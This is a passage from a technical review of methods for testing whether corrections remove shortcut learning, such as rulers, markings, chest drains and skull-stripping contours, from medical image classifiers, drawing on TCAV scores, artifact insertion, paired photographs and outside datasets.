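For their other networks, Pahde and colleagues reported the TCAV score, which is the share of images with a positive sensitivity, regardless of its size. If a ruler raised the melanoma score by 8 per unit in every image, and a correction reduced this to 0.08, the TCAV score would be 1 both before and after. Conversely, if a ruler raised the melanoma score by 8 per unit in half the images and lowered it by 8 in the rest, the TCAV score would be a neutral 0.5, although rulers affected every image.

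Dreyer and colleagues point out this weakness and also report the average size of the sensitivity. In the ResNet18 trained on the hidden message, RR-ClArC reduced that size by about 99%, while the TCAV score fell only from 1.00 to 0.76. Accuracy on biased images rose from 56.8% to 71.2%, so the drop in the TCAV score greatly understated the improvement.

Measuring the size isn't enough to show that the shortcut is gone. In a VGG16 with the same artifact, RR-ClArC brought the TCAV score to 0.49 and reduced the average size by about 97%. By both measures the shortcut was almost gone, but accuracy was 57.0% on biased images, compared with 74.3% on clean ones.

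### Heart recordings where the score got worse

In the heart recordings, the TCAV score moved in the wrong direction. The table shows how each correction performed on the biased test set, where the inserted signal had caused false alarms for left ventricular hypertrophy (LVH).

| Correction | Overall accuracy | False alarm rate for LVH | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
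| RRR | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| P-ClArC | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

P-ClArC almost eliminated the false alarms but had the worst TCAV score, possibly because projection leaves the later layers unchanged. Suppose these layers compute an LVH score as 3 times the artifact signal plus the medical evidence. P-ClArC sets the artifact signal to the same value for every patient, so it can no longer affect who gets the diagnosis. But the score would still rise by 3 if the signal rose by 1, and TCAV measures this response.

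The same disagreement occurred in a VGG16 that had learned the timestamp. Training with true masks restored nearly all of its biased accuracy, but the distance of its TCAV score from 0.5 fell only from 0.34 to 0.30.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the shortcut is gone, because it apparently averages 23 yes-or-no answers and the artifact affects only one of them. RR-ClArC and P-ClArC had the same overall accuracy, but RR-ClArC produced more than four times as many false alarms.

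A network that never reported LVH would have a false alarm rate of zero. Missing every case would also barely change overall accuracy, which would fall by less than 0.005 if a tenth of the patients had LVH. Pahde and colleagues do not report what share of the real cases the corrected networks found, so their figures show that the false alarms largely stopped but not that the networks recognise the disease.

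### Testing a correction with its own CAV

RR-ClArC trains a network to reduce its sensitivity along a CAV. If a developer then calculates the TCAV score with the same CAV, the test mostly checks whether the training reduced that sensitivity. An error in the CAV affects the correction and the test in the same way, so the test cannot reveal it.

Heatmaps can similarly favour RRR, which directly penalises the network's response to the marked pixels. Dreyer and colleagues expected RRR to leave the least relevance on an artifact for this reason, and it often did. In their VGG16 trained on faces, RRR left slightly less relevance on shirt collars than RR-ClArC did (2.0% against 2.3%), but its accuracy on images with collars was slightly lower (91.2% against 92.6%).

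Refitting the CAV on the same images after the correction would produce the same CAV, because RR-ClArC keeps the layers up to the CAV fixed, so this does not test whether the shortcut is gone. A better check is to insert the artifact into new images and record how the activations change. In the earlier example with the black circle, the sensitivity along the CAV (1, 0) was zero, but moving along the true change, (2, 2), would still raise the melanoma score by 8. A developer who has the same images with and without the artifact can also compare the predictions directly.

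### Inserting the artifact into test images

Comparing predictions for the same image with and without the artifact is the most direct test of whether the network still responds to it. The developer should count the predictions that change as well as measure accuracy, because accuracy would stay the same if the artifact turned ten correct diagnoses into errors and ten errors into correct diagnoses.

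The test can underestimate a shortcut when the insertion has little visible effect. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding a black timestamp to a dark background or brightening an already bright X-ray barely changed a network's activations. The clean test set may also contain natural artifacts that resemble the inserted ones, which makes it more like the biased test set. Pahde and colleagues found such artifacts among the supposedly clean images that scored highest on their CAVs for the black circle and the timestamp.

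An inserted artifact can also cover part of the lesion, so a developer needs a control, such as the artificial skin that Nauta and colleagues pasted into the same area.

Developers can insert medical findings as well as objects. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to add signs of a disease to a chest X-ray. In every classifier tested, adding one finding to healthy X-rays changed the predicted probabilities of all the others, so adding oedema, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia. This suggests that classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another, which a test with rulers or timestamps would miss.

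But two of the classifiers tended to report oedema whichever finding the image-editing model had added. They may have learned a shortcut, or the editing may have left traces that resemble oedema. A developer could test this by having the editing model regenerate an X-ray without adding a disease.

### Real pairs and rebalanced test sets

Testing on two photographs of the same lesion, one with a real artifact and one without, avoids most of the problems of editing images. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, used such pairs for 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant, photographed with and without surgical markings. They trained a network on skin images that they had altered so that markings strongly predicted melanoma. It had an AUC of 0.990 on the unmarked photographs and 0.902 on the marked ones. After they applied a form of adversarial training called Learning Not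 to Learn, the AUCs were 0.991 and 0.957, and the gap between them had shrunk by a little over 60%.

The researchers had no photographs with real rulers, so they pasted rulers into the unmarked images. Winkler and colleagues had earlier found no statistically significant difference between the effects of pasted and real rulers, which makes the test more credible, although a small difference could have gone undetected. The best correction raised the AUC on images with rulers from 0.831 to 0.958, compared with 0.999 on images without rulers.

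In these tests, a shortcut can cause false alarms without lowering the AUC. Suppose a network gives a benign lesion a score of 0.2 and a malignant one 0.6, and reports melanoma above 0.5. If markings add 0.35 to every score, the lesions score 0.55 and 0.95. The malignant lesion still ranks higher, so the AUC remains perfect, but the network now reports melanoma in both. A developer should therefore also compare the false alarm rates at the threshold doctors will use.

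Real pairs are rare because someone has to photograph the patient twice. A developer can more easily select existing images so that the artifact no longer predicts the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes test sets for collapsed lung grouped by whether a chest drain is present. One contained 150 images with the disease and a drain, 150 with the disease but no drain, and 300 with neither.

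Such a set can show whether a network misses patients who have not yet received a drain, but not whether drains cause false alarms, because it has no images of drains without a collapsed lung. The groups may also differ in ways other than the drain. If doctors drained only the larger collapses, the untreated cases would be harder to recognise even for a network that ignored drains.

Retraining on balanced data, as Rane and colleagues did to separate sex from binge drinking, tests a new network and not the corrected one.

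### Data from other hospitals

Images from another hospital can expose shortcuts that nobody has named. Müller and Berens list scanners, imaging protocols and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts, and all of these vary between hospitals. In the drain study, networks trained on 24,000 CheXpert images had an average AUC of 0.81 on CheXpert and 0.74 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with the same mix of disease and drains in both test sets. The drop could come from a shortcut, but it could also come from differences in patients, equipment or labelling.

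An improvement on an outside dataset is equally hard to interpret. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to make networks ignore which camera had taken a picture, using image size as a stand-in for the camera. On photographs from the Asan dataset, a method called Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC of a ResNeXt-101 from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered that of a ResNet-101 from 0.704 to 0.617. The ResNeXt-101's AUC hardly changed on dermoscopic images from a teaching atlas. A developer who tested one network on one outside dataset could therefore have concluded that the method helped, did harm or made little difference.

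Testing on outside data also fails to reveal a shortcut that works there too, as pacemakers may for detecting enlarged hearts. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) calls for results from several datasets, and its researchers labelled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from the atlas. Developers can use labels like these to check whether the correlation between artifact and diagnosis differs between the two collections.

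Hiding parts of the image is another way to look for unnamed shortcuts. If a network still recognises a disease when the relevant organ is covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of truth* (2024) reports strong evidence of shortcuts from such tests on chest X-rays. It found no sign of a shortcut in the performance figures for images used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, but warns that shortcuts can be harder to detect there. The network may rely on an artifact inside the organ, or use valid evidence when it is visible and a shortcut only when it is not.

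### When one shortcut replaces another

A network that loses one shortcut may depend more on another. Suppose many melanoma images contain both a ruler and ink, and a network adds 2 to the melanoma score for a ruler and 1 for ink. If a penalty reduces the effect of rulers to zero, further training can raise the effect of ink to 3, because training still rewards a high score for these images. A test that inserts rulers into images would then suggest that the penalty had fully worked, even though the network had become three times as sensitive to ink.

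Pahde and colleagues (2023) looked for this in an experiment that corrected a VGG16 for three artifacts in turn. The table shows the percentage of relevance on each artifact and the percentage accuracy on images with that artifact pasted in.

| Corrected so far | Relevance: marker | Relevance: band-aid | Relevance: ruler | Accuracy: marker | Accuracy: band-aid | Accuracy: ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
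| None | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Marker | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 |
| Marker, band-aid | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| All three | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Correcting one artifact did not clearly make the network rely more on another. Correcting the marker even reduced the relevance on band-aids by about 10 percentage points, possibly because the network represents the two with overlapping features. Relevance on the marker rose slightly in the last round, but accuracy on images with markers did not fall.

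This is only weak evidence that substitution is rare. The researchers retrained only the last layers, and they warn that retraining more of the network might introduce new shortcuts. The penalties they kept in place also prevented the network from returning to the earlier artifacts. An artifact that nobody looked for could have gained influence without appearing in the table.

Studies of non-medical images give more reason for concern. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing one shortcut increased dependence on others. In *MiMu* (2025), transformers trained on everyday photographs relied strongly on backgrounds when these were the only shortcut, but less when the training images also contained watermarks. If the presence of one shortcut during training reduces reliance on another, removing the first could increase reliance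 on the second.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found a possible medical example when they combined corrections. Adding a correction for rulers to the one for cameras lowered the ResNeXt-101's AUC on three of the five outside test sets and raised it on two. On the Asan photographs, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.747. The ruler correction may have shifted the network towards another shortcut or damaged valid features, and the AUC alone is not enough to tell which.

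Preparing images for training can also introduce a new cue. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examined a common step that removes everything but the brain from a scan. The study used 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Networks trained on the stripped scans had an average accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 71.1% for the full scans. Accuracy remained between 78% and 82% when the researchers also reduced the stripped scans to black and white, removing the contrast between grey and white matter.

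Heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans highlighted the edge of the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks used the contours created by the stripping. They trained each network from scratch and were not trying to correct a known shortcut, so this is not quite a case of one shortcut replacing another. The contour may also be partly valid evidence of Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the brain. But because the stripped scans contained no skull, a test that checked only for reliance on the skull would have found none and missed the new cue.

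After each correction, a developer has to repeat the tests for every known artifact and search again for unknown ones. The search should use images left out of the correction, and for each artifact, the final comparison should include patients with and without the disease. Otherwise, a network that has switched to another shortcut can look the same as one that has learned to recognise the disease.
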